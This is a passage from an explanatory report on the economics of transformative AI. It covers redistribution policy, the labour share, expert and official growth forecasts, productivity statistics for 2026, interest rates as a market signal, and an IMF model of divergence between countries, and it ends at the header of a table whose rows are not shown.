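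Inequality and poverty also call for different remedies. Trammell and Patel argue that taxes on natural resources would not be enough to fix inequality, because such taxes can raise no more than about 5 per cent of income. But if output were twenty times as high, 5 per cent of it would equal all of today's output. A government that could collect such a tax could therefore make everyone comfortable while leaving the richest almost as rich.

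Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare proposals ranging from taxes on robots, energy and AI output to state-issued permits for computing. They favour either universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in capital, or a universal basic income funded by capital taxes. Because software is easy to copy, they expect chips and robots to become the scarce inputs and earn nearly all income. Policies that don't reach the owners of that capital would therefore miss most of the money. The framework deliberately leaves out how people save and how markets work, so it is more useful for predicting where the income will go than for estimating how heavily a government could tax it before investment suffered.

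Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that policy has to be adaptive because his scenarios with Suh differ so much. For example, a permanent income for displaced workers would suit the 20-year scenario, while temporary support might be enough if wages recovered after nine years.

### Wages and jobs so far

The American labour share is near its lowest level since records began in 1947. It fell from 63.9 per cent in early 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by Popular Information. It was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a third-quarter share 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, which implies about 53 per cent. These figures cover only nonfarm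 businesses, so they aren't directly comparable with the two-thirds in Kaldor's rule.

Most of the decline in the labour share came before today's AI could have had much effect. The share fell by about one percentage point in the year to mid-2026, more than twice the average pace since 2000, but a single year is weak evidence of a new trend. Economists also disagree about whether there has been a long decline. In the interview with Patel, Imas cited a paper by Atkinson in which the labour share has not fallen once the accounting rules are held constant. Trammell and Korinek think forces other than AI easily explain any recent rise in capital's share.

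Employment has also held up. Imas notes that the prime-age employment rate is at its highest apart from the peak in 2000. But the rate could stay high even if many workers were harmed. When automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators over about twenty years from 1920, most of the operators found other work, but at lower pay. AI also affects workers differently. Studies that Trammell and Korinek cite found that it narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers in coding, customer service and writing, but widened it in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

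A slowly falling labour share alongside high employment fits Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, in which wages rise indefinitely. It fits the early years of their 20-year scenario just as well, because wages also rise in that scenario before they collapse.

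## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Recent data on wages and jobs fit several very different futures, so forecasters have to rely on models and judgement. Their estimates of how much AI will add to growth run from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to several tens. The estimates are also hard to compare, because some are for a rise in the level of GDP over a period and others are for a growth rate. The conversion is

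extra growth per year = (1 + total gain)^(1/years) − 1

A gain of 7 per cent over ten years, for example, adds about 0.7 points to growth in each of those years.

The table applies this to estimates that the Council of Economic Advisers collected. They come from Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, the consultancies Oxford Economics and PwC, the bank Goldman Sachs, and a paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

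| Estimate | Gain in GDP | Period and region | Extra growth per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9 to 1.6 per cent | 10 years, US | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 1.5 per cent | 10 years, US | 0.15 |
| Oxford Economics (2024) | 1.8 to 4 per cent | 8 years, US | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7 per cent | 10 years, world | 0.7 |
| PwC (2025) | 1 to 15 per cent | 10 years, world | 0.1 to 1.4 |
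| BIS (2024) | 20 to 45 per cent | 10 years, US | 1.8 to 3.8 |

All six assume that AI replaces only part of human work. The Council says that AI able to do every human task is generally outside the scope of its report, though it cites Hanson's figure of 45 per cent a year. The table is therefore useful for judging the effects of AI as a tool, but provides little information about transformative AI. The BIS range is the highest partly because it includes only the versions of the calculation in which AI affects every sector to some degree.

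The Council also argues that the lowest estimates already look too low, because AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025. But that figure measures spending on building AI, whereas the low estimates concern what firms will gain from using it, which could be small even after heavy spending.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu's estimate is among the lowest and is also easy to check, because it comes from multiplying four numbers. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, asks what fraction of the economy's tasks AI will affect within ten years and how much cheaper it will make them. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out the inputs as follows:

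- AI could substantially speed up tasks that account for 19.9 per cent of GDP.
- Firms will find AI profitable for 23 per cent of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of a system with the cost of the workers it would replace.
- Where firms use AI, labour costs fall by 27 per cent. This is the average of a 40 per cent productivity gain among analysts and a 14 per cent gain among customer-service staff.
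- Labour makes up 57 per cent of the cost of the affected tasks.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of GDP that AI affects, 4.6 per cent. Multiplying the last two gives how much cheaper the affected tasks become, 15.4 per cent. The product of these two results is a rise in TFP of 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The GDP gain in the table is larger because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital.

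The last multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, according to which a fall in the cost of a task raises TFP by the task's share of GDP times the percentage fall in cost. If a bakery spends 4.6 per cent of its revenue on icing cakes and icing becomes 15.4 per cent cheaper, it saves 0.7 per cent of its revenue, no matter how easily it could switch to plain cakes.

The theorem is reliable only for small changes, because weak links limit the gain from large ones. Acemoglu's method therefore suits modest tools much better than it suits AI that makes a third of all work nearly free.

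### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and arrived at an estimate almost ten times as high.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that AI could affect | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
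| Extra TFP growth per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

Their strongest correction is to the second row. Acemoglu's 23 per cent reflects what computer vision cost at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not become cheaper. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year. At that rate, AI would be profitable for about half of the tasks within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would be profitable for about 80 per cent.

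The biggest change, in the first row, is less secure. The 60 per cent is a share of tasks, and it comes from a study that looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks they involve. Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is similar. They apply a 40 per cent saving, measured among programmers, analysts and customer-service staff, to all the work in that 60 per cent where AI is profitable. Programming and writing suit language models unusually well, so the average saving across such a large part of the economy could easily be smaller.

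With the lowest and highest inputs Aghion and Bunel found in the literature, the formula gives between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. Neither calculation includes AI's effect on research, which they say could raise growth permanently. They add that a few large technology companies already dominate data and computing power, and could hold growth back by keeping out new firms.

Aghion and Bunel based a second estimate on two earlier technology booms. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 per cent a year before the First World War to 3.1 per cent in 1921–32, as factories reorganised around electric motors. In the United States it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent in 1996–2007, as firms adopted computers and the internet. If AI had similar effects, it would raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. This estimate attributes each acceleration entirely to one technology,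 which is generous. Both booms also ended, and growth fell to 1.4 per cent in Europe and 1.0 per cent in the United States. An AI boom that followed this pattern would make a country permanently richer but would not permanently raise its growth rate.

Most of these estimates predate 2025 and describe AI that is now far out of date, but few of their authors have changed their minds in print. Acemoglu's paper used the same method when it appeared in a journal in 2025. Aghion and Bunel repeated their historical range of 0.8 to 1.3 points in a later newspaper column, *Ignore the doomsayers*. In a later calculation, Goldman Sachs assumes that AI raises productivity by 15 per cent over about ten years, or 1.4 points a year.

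### Official projections

Most official forecasters expect the present growth regime to continue. Karger and colleagues compared nine forecasts of American GDP growth for 2025 to 2029, including those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Eight of the nine were between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent a year, and the White House budget office's was 2.8 per cent. Only the CBO and the OECD forecast growth as far ahead as the late 2040s, at 1.3 and 1.6 per cent respectively. These rates are for total GDP, which grows faster than output per person when the population is growing.

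In February 2026, the CBO included a specific assumption about AI and productivity in its main budget projection for the first time, according to 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. According to the same summary, a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth would alter federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. At that rate, the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's would change deficits by nearly $2 trillion over the same period.

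Even so, the CBO does not expect AI to produce a new growth regime. In October 2026 its director said it was "probably not plausible" that the economy would grow by the 5 to 6 per cent a year needed to stabilise the national debt without changes to taxes or spending (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had argued for 3 per cent.

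OECD researchers estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. The upper end would be a large boost, but only about as large as the one from electricity.

### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

The most detailed evidence on what experts believe comes from a survey about the American economy that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They took eight hours on average to complete it.

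Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI was at least as reliable as a human professional and cost no more.

- In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes good literature reviews but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
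- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and could replace nearly all of a company's customer-service staff. Cars can drive themselves anywhere a person could drive.
- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. It cuts research that used to take years to months or days. Robots can do any factory job and can fix the plumbing in any home.

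The table shows the average probability that each group gave to rapid progress and its median forecasts of annual GDP growth, in per cent. It combines the AI company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth 2025–29 | If progress is rapid | Growth 2045–49 | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
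| AI experts | 16 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 13 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 18 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their central forecast for economic growth is 2.5 per cent, barely above the 2.4 per cent of the previous five years. Even if progress is rapid, they expect growth of 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s, a rate the United States last sustained for a decade from 1992 to 2001. The economy would then be 25 per cent larger in 2050 than in their central forecast. In this scenario, they also expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6 to 55 per cent, while output per hour would grow by 4 per cent a year.

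They were much less sure about growth under rapid progress than about their central forecast. Their typical 80 per cent range for the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 per cent, according to Karger and colleagues. The AI experts' range was 2.3 to 9.3 per cent, and a quarter of these experts gave a central forecast of 10 per cent or more.

The economists most often explained their caution by saying that firms adopt new technology slowly. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that very capable AI could reduce growth by causing unrest, war or a catastrophe. The most optimistic fifth of respondents emphasised scientific breakthroughs, and some of them doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure.

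Slow adoption explains the forecasts for this decade better than those for the late 2040s. In the rapid scenario, firms would by then have had at least fifteen years to adopt AI that could do most jobs for no more than a human costs. The economists expected AI to assist with 62 per cent of working hours by 2050 in that scenario. Electricity also took decades to spread, but growth rose once factories reorganised around it. A forecaster who expects growth of only 3.5 per cent so long after AI overtakes people must also believe that something else would hold it down, such as weak links, regulation or political turmoil.

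The survey may have made the answers more cautious. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth figures displayed prominently in the questionnaire. Only about 3 per cent of the experts contacted completed the survey, and only two of the economists who did were from the sample of well-known economists. To correct for who took part, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced economists and to those in North America, which lowered the growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 per cent.

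### Forecasts of much faster growth

The highest forecasts assume AI that can replace people in most work. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for and against economic growth accelerating roughly tenfold, to about 30 per cent a year. They called growth at that rate explosive, whether or not the rate keeps rising. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even if AI that can broadly substitute for human labour arrives. Their main reasons for doubt were regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want.

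Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, turns a similar argument into a simulation. Investment in chips and better algorithms determines how many tasks AI can automate. Automation raises output, which funds more investment. The model includes the costs of expanding quickly, but growth can still rise far above anything on record. Users choose the assumptions, so GATE is more useful for working out what they imply than for forecasting. Sceptics dispute its central assumption that enough computing power eventually automates any task.

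Heads of AI companies have made equally striking predictions, often about jobs. Karger and colleagues cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear while the world becomes much richer. They also cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Amodei has also written that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible. Neither man's predictions come with a model that others could test, and both run companies that raise money on the promise of transformative AI. The AI experts in the survey, about half of whom worked at such companies, expected far less even if AI progressed rapidly.

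### Why the forecasts differ

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become and much less about economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In the economists' forecasts of growth for 2025–29, disagreement about the effects of AI of a given ability accounted for 16 per cent of the variation, while disagreement about how quickly AI would progress accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

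This result arises partly because the economists expect AI progress to have little effect on growth. Their median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.0 per cent under slow progress and 3.3 per cent under rapid progress, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. For someone who shared their slow-progress forecast but expected 30 per cent growth under rapid progress, the same move would raise it by 2.8 points. In a hypothetical example from Karger and colleagues, two forecasters expect growth of 6 and 8 per cent under rapid progress, and differences between the scenarios account for 89 per cent of the variation. The survey explains the disagreement among its respondents, but it doesn't explain why most of them disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu.

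The scenarios were also broad. The rapid-progress scenario had no upper limit, so two economists who both considered it might have imagined very different AI capabilities. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics in the survey could therefore be disagreement about AI.

For the lower estimates, Cunningham seems to be right. *AI Economics* (2026) replaces the older studies in Acemoglu's formula with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, and gets 0.7 to 1.8 points a year instead of about 0.06. Both calculations use the same economics, so the difference comes from what AI can do and how people use it.

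Expectations about robotics may explain much of the gap between the survey and the high forecasts. Respondents who departed from the written scenarios usually assumed faster progress in cognitive abilities and slower progress in robotics. Jones and Tonetti calculate a 19 per cent gain from automating all cognitive work, which would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth over a decade. The economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s is 1.5 points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, which is close to what that calculation implies for AI that can think but cannot do physical work.

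The 19 per cent assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At 0.75, which is less likely, the same AI would add about 13 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. Economists and AI researchers who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore still differ by more than 10 points in their forecasts of annual growth because they assume different elasticities.

The speed of adoption also matters. A 19 per cent gain adds only 0.6 points a year if it takes thirty years instead of ten. The economists expected generative AI to assist with 10 per cent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 per cent in 2024, or 24 per cent under rapid progress. Even the higher figure is cautious, because AI in the rapid scenario outperforms most workers at no greater cost. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms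 still used AI lightly or not at all, though adoption was growing rapidly.

Regulation is the hardest factor to quantify. The survey asked about AI's abilities and reminded respondents that laws or social norms could delay its use. A government could require a human doctor, driver or lawyer long after machines can do the work. Erdil and Besiroglu also treat regulation as one of the main uncertainties, so optimists and sceptics partly agree on this point.

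Regulation and slow adoption can hold back growth at the frontier, and because both vary by country, they could also widen international gaps. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, presented an estimate that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 points in Europe, according to MS2Discovery. If that difference lasted twenty years, American productivity would rise by about 15 per cent relative to Europe's, a noticeable gap but far smaller than the Great Divergence.

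### Assumptions that 2026 has overtaken

Some of the survey's assumptions about AI were out of date within a year. One question tested whether respondents knew how long a software task AI could complete at least half the time. The correct answer, from August 2025, was a task that takes a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. AI can now do much longer tasks, and in software and mathematics it has already passed the level that the slow scenario describes for the end of 2030. Household robots and self-driving cars have advanced much less. Many respondents expected this uneven progress, but it makes the slow scenario, to which economists gave a 39 per cent chance, a poor description of AI as a whole.

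Opinions about AI were already changing before the survey closed. A separate panel answered a shorter version between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey, and its median AI expert gave it 23 per cent, compared with 15. The panels had different members, so events may not explain the whole difference.

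Growth forecasts moved much less. Economists on the second panel still expected growth of 2.5 per cent for 2025–29. For the late 2040s, they expected 3.0 per cent instead of 2.5, or 4.0 per cent instead of 3.5 under rapid progress. News of more capable AI will therefore barely change most economists' growth forecasts unless they also come to expect more growth from such AI. Even if economists in the main survey became certain of rapid progress, their forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only one percentage point.

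## Do the economic data show an acceleration yet?

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, because quarterly rates vary widely. In 2025 the rate was 0.1 per cent in the first quarter, 4 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts growth over the past three years at about 2.5 per cent a year, well below the 3.5 per cent of 1992 to 2001.

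Output per hour worked has done better because hours have hardly grown. In the year to the third quarter, output rose 2.6 per cent and hours 0.2 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first and last rows of the table below come from that release and exclude farms. The others come from the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) and cover all business.

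| Period | Growth in output per hour (per cent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3 |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Labour productivity is growing about a percentage point faster than in the slow years after 2004, but only slightly faster than its post-war average. The quarterly rate of 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020, is much less informative, since statisticians had put it at 3.6 per cent a month earlier.

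TFP is a better measure of technical progress than labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has quarterly estimates up to mid-2026, which also separate out how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The following breakdown is based on these estimates.

| Source of growth in output per hour, year to mid-2026 | Percentage points |
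|---|---|
| More capital per hour, and changes in the mix of workers | 0.9 |
| Working people and machines harder | 1.5 |
| Everything else, including better technology | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The last two components add up to TFP growth of 1.1 per cent, close to the average of 1.2 per cent that Jones and Tonetti found for 1950 to 2023. The −0.4 mostly reflects the noise in single-year estimates and does not mean that technology got worse. But the breakdown shows no sign of a jump in efficiency. Growth in the government's annual series also slowed, from 1.5 per cent in 2024 to 0.8 per cent in 2025, according to Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* (2026).

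### Building AI and using it

AI enters GDP first as spending on data centres, chips and software, and later through what firms produce with them. The Council of Economic Advisers' figure of 1.3 per cent for early 2025 covers only the spending. The Council puts information-processing equipment and software at a quarter of American investment, or a little over 4 per cent of GDP. This spending grew at an annual rate of 28 per cent in the first half of 2025. Multiplying its share of GDP by its growth rate gives a contribution of about 1.2 percentage points to GDP growth, close to the Council's figure.

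This calculation includes ordinary laptops and payroll software. It also ignores imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip made entirely in Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so American GDP doesn't change. Estimates for 2025 differ mainly for this reason. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the contribution of AI-related investment at about 1 percentage point without subtracting imports, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs allowed for them and called the contribution "basically zero".

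In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, US investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and investment in software at 9.6 per cent (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Given their shares of GDP, they added roughly 1 percentage point to growth before subtracting imports. If, for illustration, three-quarters of the equipment was imported, the net contribution was about 0.4 points, between a tenth and a quarter of the 3.4 per cent total. Consumer spending added nearly 3 points.

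Even the net figure doesn't show how much of the country's growth is due to AI. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that data centres squeezed out home building, so some of the spending replaced other investment. But AI may also have added to growth by raising consumption. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) attributes much of the growth in consumption to richer households whose shares had gained value, and AI companies account for a good part of those gains.

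Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If spending on data centres climbs from 1 to 2 per cent of GDP in a year, it adds a percentage point to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 2 per cent, it adds almost nothing the next year, and any lasting boost to growth has to come from what the data centres are used for.

### Why productivity may lag

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that measured productivity falls and then rises after a major invention, following a J-shaped curve. Suppose a law firm has 100 employees and ten of them spend a year reorganising records, rewriting procedures and training colleagues to work with AI. The firm serves 10 per cent fewer clients, so its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although the ten have built something valuable. When the new procedures later allow the firm to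 serve more clients, statisticians count the whole gain as efficiency, because they never recorded the investment.

Across an economy, the error in measured TFP growth is roughly

measured − true growth = (hidden capital's share of income × its growth) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth)

If hidden investment is 2 per cent of output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while hidden capital earns 1 per cent of income and grows by 20 per cent, official TFP growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. Once investment slows and the capital is in place, official TFP growth is too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that by the end of 2017, hidden investment connected with computers and software had left the official level of American TFP 15.9 per cent too low.

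Electricity is the classic case of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened a power station in New York. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. The big gains came in the 1920s, when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Computers took decades too. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The productivity boom of 1996 to 2004 began nine years later.

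Researchers at the San Francisco Fed see a resemblance between the recent data and the start of the mid-1990s boom. Their statistical model divides history into periods of high and low productivity growth. Using data up to the end of 2025, they estimated a 57 per cent chance that the economy had entered a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only a 21 per cent chance based on TFP. Labour productivity also pulled ahead of TFP in the mid-1990s, and the same model, using data only up to 1997, would not have shown with confidence that a boom had begun.

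The J-curve argument's weakness is that it fits disappointing figures as well as good ones. An invention that never raises productivity also begins with heavy spending and no gain. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found some direct evidence for a J-curve among American manufacturers, whose productivity fell after they adopted AI and later recovered. However, that study covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT.

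### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts goods and services at the prices people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it, however useful it is. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson tried to measure the missing value by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Across 82 million users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, many times what the leading AI companies earned from generative AI that year.

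Falling prices also make real output hard to measure. Suppose a company used to pay a translator $1,000 for a job that AI now does for $1. If statisticians treat the two translations as the same service, they record a 99.9 per cent fall in price and no change in real output. If they treat the AI version as a new product, real output appears to fall by almost $1,000 until somebody spends the savings on something else. The quality of the two translations is hard to compare, so the official figures could err in either direction.

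Neither problem is large enough to hide transformative growth. The $97 billion was about 0.3 per cent of American GDP, and even if the value had tripled by 2026, it would have added only a few tenths of a percentage point a year to growth. GDP also missed much of the value of antibiotics and search engines, so adding AI's free benefits to today's growth while leaving past figures unadjusted would exaggerate any acceleration.

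### Studies of AI use and productivity

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers how much time generative AI saved them. In late 2025 they estimated that the savings could have raised national productivity by as much as 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT appeared, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Productivity had also accelerated more in industries whose workers reported larger time savings. This is one of the few links between AI use and official statistics, but it is only a correlation, and fast-improving industries may have adopted AI sooner.

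A study of European firms by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, published in early 2026, tried to isolate the causal effect of adopting AI and found that it raised labour productivity by about 4 per cent. The two results are compatible, because if adopters produced a third of output, a 4 per cent gain among them would raise national productivity by about 1.3 per cent.

In a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Even if these estimates are accurate for the tools of 2023 to 2025, they may not predict the effects of AI agents that can work for a day unaided.

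### Interest rates as a forecast

If investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates should already be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. In the standard model, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + θg

where ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they grow richer. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, growth of 2 per cent implies a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent implies 11. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, who developed the argument for AI, add that an expected catastrophe would raise rates too, since nobody saves for a future they don't expect to see.

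Investors are unsure whether or when such growth will come, which makes the effect much smaller. If there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone will be so rich in ten years that another $100 hardly matters, a bond that pays $100 then is worth 20 per cent less today. This raises its yield by about 2.3 percentage points. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

| Chance of extreme abundance before the bond pays | Extra yield, 10-year bond (points) | Extra yield, 30-year bond (points) |
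|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20 per cent | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 50 per cent | 7.2 | 2.3 |

The real yield on ten-year American government bonds rose from about −1 per cent in 2021 to around 2 per cent in 2023–25. Central banks' fight against inflation explains most of that rise. If investors saw a 50 per cent chance of extreme abundance within ten years, the yield would be far higher than 2 per cent, but the current level could easily be consistent with a 10 per cent chance.

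Short-term interest rates are even weaker evidence of a boom. Mutikani (2026) reported in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* on 8 December 2026 that the Federal Reserve was about to raise its rate to between 4 and 4.25 per cent. Subtracting core inflation of 3.3 per cent leaves a real rate of less than 1 per cent.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, shows how much the prediction depends on who will own AI. In the model, AI eventually takes over all work and TFP growth jumps to 30 per cent a year. If everyone keeps an equal share of the income from AI labour, the one-year interest rate beforehand stays at about 3 per cent. If the income goes to people in proportion to the capital they own when AI arrives, the rate rises to between 10 and 16 per cent, because households rush to buy capital and bonds, which bring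 no claim on AI labour, must pay far more to attract buyers. Actual rates are far below that range, so either few investors expect such a rush or they don't expect it soon.

In a 2025 study, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Taken at face value, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth or worry less about extreme outcomes. But there were few releases, and other news moved bond markets in the same weeks.

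The main objection to reading rates as a forecast is that the people who expect transformative AI may have little influence on bond prices. They can buy shares in chipmakers instead, and betting against thirty-year bonds ties up money for a long time. People who fear losing their wages might also save more, which would lower yields if they put the money into bonds. Rates could also rise because of government deficits or heavy borrowing to build data centres, even if investors don't expect explosive growth. Low rates are therefore moderate evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but weak evidence about whether it will happen.

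### Telling a boom from a new growth regime

An investment boom and a change of growth regime look alike at first, since both begin with heavy spending. They should differ later.

| Measure | Investment boom | New growth regime |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | Rises while firms add equipment, then slows | Keeps rising after investment levels off |
| TFP, adjusted for how hard firms work their people and machines | Changes little | Rises for years, in many industries |
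| Long-term real interest rates | Rise with borrowing, then fall back | Stay high as people come to expect faster growth |

So far the American figures look more like a boom than a new growth regime. Extra capital and higher utilisation account for all of the recent growth in output per hour, and manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The figure that best fits a new regime is the 5 per cent rise in output per hour at non-financial corporations over the same year. Two more years like that, with total factor productivity also rising, would be hard to explain as a boom in data centres.

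A small acceleration takes longer to detect than a large one. Suppose annual TFP growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points. An increase of 5 points would then stand out within a year. Statisticians would need about nine years of data to be confident of a 1-point increase, and about twenty for the 0.68 points that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI. An increase of 0.07 points, Acemoglu's estimate, would be too small to detect.

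## Why might AI widen the gap between countries?

Poor countries could fall behind even if new machines went on sale everywhere at the same time. Labour-saving machines are most profitable where wages are high, as in Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, so the same invention can raise output most in countries that are already rich. Alonso, Berg and colleagues at the IMF (2020) model this effect in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, using a rich and a poor country that differ only in total factor productivity (TFP).

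Both countries use ordinary capital, workers and "robots", which here means AI and any other technology that does a worker's job. Workers cannot move abroad, and robots cost the same everywhere. The rich country starts with 15 times the income of the poor one, which is the ratio between the United States and low-income countries, and robots account for 4 per cent of the rich country's income. Robots then become twice as productive in both countries.

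### Why robots pay first where wages are high

Firms add robots until another one costs as much as the labour it saves. Higher wages therefore lead to more robots per worker, and in the model

robots per worker, rich ÷ robots per worker, poor = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. Wages are 14 to 15 times higher in the rich country. If σ is 1, the rich country has 15 times as many robots per worker, but its workers also cost 15 times as much, so robots earn 4 per cent of income in both places. If σ is 3, it has almost 2,800 times as many, and robots earn next to nothing in the poor country.

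When robots improve, countries that already rely on them gain more. Alonso and colleagues report a long-run gain of 39 per cent for the rich country at a σ of 3. The rest of this table comes from solving the model's equations for the other cases.

| σ | Robots' initial share of income, poor country | GDP gain, rich country | GDP gain, poor country | Income ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
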